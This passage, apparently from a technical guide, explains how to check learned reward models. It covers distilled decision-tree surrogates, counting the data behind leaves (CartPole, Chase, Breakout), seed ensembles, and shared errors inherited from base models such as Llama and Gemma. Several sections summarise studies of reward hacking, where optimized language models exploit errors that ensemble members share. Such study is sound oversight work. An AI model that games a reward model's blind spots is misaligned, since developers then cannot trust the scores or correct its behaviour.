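Comparing cell 7 with cell 10 would not be enough, because R predicts the answer correctly whether the truth is −1 or 0 and would look right even if it were off by 1. A few answers are sufficient when the models disagree this strongly. If people had no preference between cells 7 and 10, the chance that five of them all chose cell 7 would be 1 in 32.

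If the new answers show that R is wrong, the engineer should add them to R's training data. The engineer then has to retrain R and distil a new S from it, since the old tree was distilled from the previous version of R.

This method can't detect errors that the reward network and its surrogate share, so people should also watch some ordinary rollouts of π_S and π_R, including some from unusual starting points. Someone who watched the CartPole policies start near the edge of the permitted range would have seen the cart leave it.

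### Counting the data behind a leaf

Unlike a network, a tree lets an engineer count and inspect the samples that determine each leaf's value.

Bewley and colleagues did this for the best of their trees on Chase, the pursuit task in their aircraft simulator. The tree learned from preferences and had 17 leaves, and its rewards had a correlation of 0.903 with the true reward over the steps of its 200 training trajectories. However, one leaf gave a high reward to states in which the jets were more than 73 units apart, which is a bad position in this task. The leaf contained a single step, from the eighth best of the 200 trajectories. With no other steps to average in, its reward reflected the excellent flight as a whole rather than the bad position at that step.

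A leaf's value can be correct even when the leaf contains few steps. The leaf for flying below an altitude of 50 contained only 30 steps from four trajectories, but its low value was correct. Bewley and colleagues traced this value to 49 comparisons between a trajectory that passed through the leaf and one that passed through its neighbour above the threshold. In all 49, the judge preferred the trajectory that stayed out of the low-altitude leaf. The number of comparisons, and whether they agree, is more informative than the number of steps.

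A high count can also be misleading. The corridor's right leaf contains 2,000 logged states, but only ten come from the disputed cells, so the count should cover only the disputed states. A wide spread of R inside the leaf is also a warning sign. Bewley and colleagues found one leaf whose true rewards varied widely, with several very low values, and suggested that it needed another split, perhaps at the altitude threshold.

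In a distilled tree, a leaf fitted on few states may reflect a problem in S or in R. The leaf's value may be poor because it averages R over too few states, which is easy to check by using R to score a thousand more states from the same box. If the average changes, the error was in S. But if S was fitted on the same trajectories that people compared to train R, then R also had little training data in that region, and more outputs of R won't help. Suppose the ten corridor states came from two trajectories that appeared in six comparisons. The −1 then rests on six human judgments, all of which also depended on the rest of the trajectory.

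Some leaves never receive a frame, including two of the four in the first Breakout tree. Kalra and Brown added a penalty that pushed every node to send about half of the frames each way. With soft output, the penalty raised the average Breakout score from 20.2 to 83.5 but lowered the Beam Rider score from 237.2 to 39.9, so forcing data into every leaf is not a reliable fix.

Leaf counts also show little about rules missing from the tree. In Chase, the ideal distance between the jets is 20 units, but the tree's smallest distance split is at 43.3. Bewley and colleagues suspect that the data had too few comparisons to show the difference, and suggest choosing comparisons more deliberately. The omission did no visible harm, since flights planned with this tree scored slightly better than flights planned with the true reward.

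### Training several networks on the same data

If the comparisons used to train R are still available, engineers can train four more networks on them, changing only the random seed, and score the disputed states with all five. This takes some compute but no new labels and no policy training.

The scores need a common scale first. Comparisons constrain only differences in total reward, so the scores of two equally good networks can differ by a constant or a factor. One solution is to subtract each network's average score over the logged states and divide by its standard deviation, and to do the same for S.

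Suppose that, after this step, the tree gives cell 10 a score of 1 and the five networks give it −1.0, −0.9, −1.1, −1.0 and −1.0. The networks agree with one another but not with S, which suggests that S is too simple or that its log had too few states from this region. Refitting can separate these explanations. If adding states from the region closes the gap while the tree stays the same size, the log had too few of them. If only adding leaves closes it, the tree was too small.

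Now suppose the networks' scores are 0.9, −1.0, 0.2, 1.4 and −0.6, with a standard deviation of 1. The tree's score of 1 lies well inside their range. The data do not determine the reward in cell 10, and R's value there is an arbitrary result of its seed. S is still unfaithful wherever it differs from R, but using a leaf to copy this value would be pointless. New comparisons that include cell 10 would be more useful.

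Research on language models shows that reward networks trained on the same data often disagree. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models with the same data and settings, and the models gave widely varying scores to the same reply to a question about who created Superman. Some of this spread may be harmless, because comparing replies to the same question does not fix the overall level of the scores for that question. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) argues more generally that a limited set of preferences cannot separate the true reward from incorrect alternatives.

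The evidence from optimized behaviour is more important. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) optimized language models against one reward model and scored the results with another trained on the same comparisons. The second model's scores did not improve, so the two models' agreement did not extend to the text that optimization produced.

### When all the networks make the same mistake

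Networks trained on the same data may agree because they make the same mistake, so their agreement on a state does not show that the data determine its reward.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much agreement can show. In a simple version of their model, each network's error in a state is the sum of a part c that all the networks share and a part u that belongs to that network alone. With J networks,

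variance of the error of their average = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) / J

Disagreement here means the average squared distance between the networks' scores and their mean. The shared part c doesn't appear in the second formula, so disagreement doesn't measure it. For five networks with Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.01, the disagreement is only 0.008, but the error of their average has a variance of 1.002. If instead Var(c) = 0 and Var(u) = 1, the disagreement is 0.8, a hundred times larger, while the variance of the error is only 0.2.

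They also prove that no calculation on the scores can get around this. Adding some amount to the true reward in a state and subtracting the same amount from every network's error there leaves the scores unchanged. If five networks all give cell 10 a reward of 1, the true reward may be 1 with no error, or −1 with a shared error of 2. Deciding between these two possibilities requires evidence from outside the networks or an assumption about how their errors arise.

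The formulas also show when averaging helps. The false peaks in the tabular gridworld were in u, so averaging five networks removed them. Averaging would not have removed an error in c.

For language models, one known source of shared error is the *base model*, the pretrained model from which developers build the reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles generalized better when their members started from different pretraining seeds than when they differed only in the fine-tuning seed. Several kinds of reward hacking persisted even in the better ensembles because all the members made similar errors.

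*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) measures the influence of the base model more directly. The researchers had reward models score every word in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about individual achievement and freedom higher than models built on Google's Gemma did, and the Gemma models ranked words about love and relationships higher. The difference remained when the researchers trained both kinds themselves with identical data and settings.

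More data narrowed the difference between Llama and Gemma, and about 100,000 comparisons were enough to mitigate it. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after the same number of comparisons. A pair of publicly released Llama and Gemma models still differed after more than 630,000, though their developers used a training method that may preserve more of the base model. Christian and colleagues tested only a few dimensions of value, mostly with one-word answers.

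Five networks built on Gemma could all score "love" highest while a network built on Llama might disagree, so agreement across seeds may not be independent confirmation. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a related bias, in which reward models rate text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do, whichever dataset they were trained on. Engineers who use this test on language models should therefore vary the base model as well as the seed.

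Even a varied panel of models may be equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. If the errors of J models have an average correlation ρ, the panel is equivalent to J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent models. Afrin and Shihab estimated this number at about 1.5 for a panel of four language-model judges. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even a very large panel would be equivalent to no more than 1.8 independent models. The estimate may be too low, because they measured the judges' errors against the scores of another learned model.

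If the outside reference is noisy, its noise enters every network's measured error and looks like a shared mistake. For example, if the average of the networks has an error variance of 0.5 and a person's ratings have a noise variance of 1, the difference between them has a variance of 1.5, so the networks' error variance appears three times larger than it is. A second person with independent errors solves the problem. The method subtracts each person's rating from the networks' average for each state, removes the mean of each set of differences, and multiplies the two differences for each state together. The average of these products is 0.5, because the noise of the two raters cancels out.

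The method fails if the raters share a bias, which is more likely when models replace people. Afrin and Shihab used two models from different families as references, and the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions. On the open-ended questions, the conclusion about the panel depended on which model they used as the reference.

A surrogate distilled from R is even less useful than a second network for checking R. It learned from R's outputs and inherits R's mistakes, so its agreement with R is no evidence that R is right. A tree trained directly on the comparisons is somewhat more independent, because it shares only the data with R. In CartPole, sharing the data was still enough for both models to miss the same rule.

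Reward networks trained with other seeds would probably also have failed to learn the position limit. Kalra and Brown's ten seeds seem to have varied the policy training and not the reward network, so their results do not settle this. In the random trajectories, position almost never affects the reward, so a network that doesn't use position fits the comparisons about as well as the true reward does. Different data would help, such as episodes in which the cart starts near the limit with the pole upright. The cart then crosses 2.4 units while the pole is still up, so the comparisons depend on the position limit, which every model had failed to learn.
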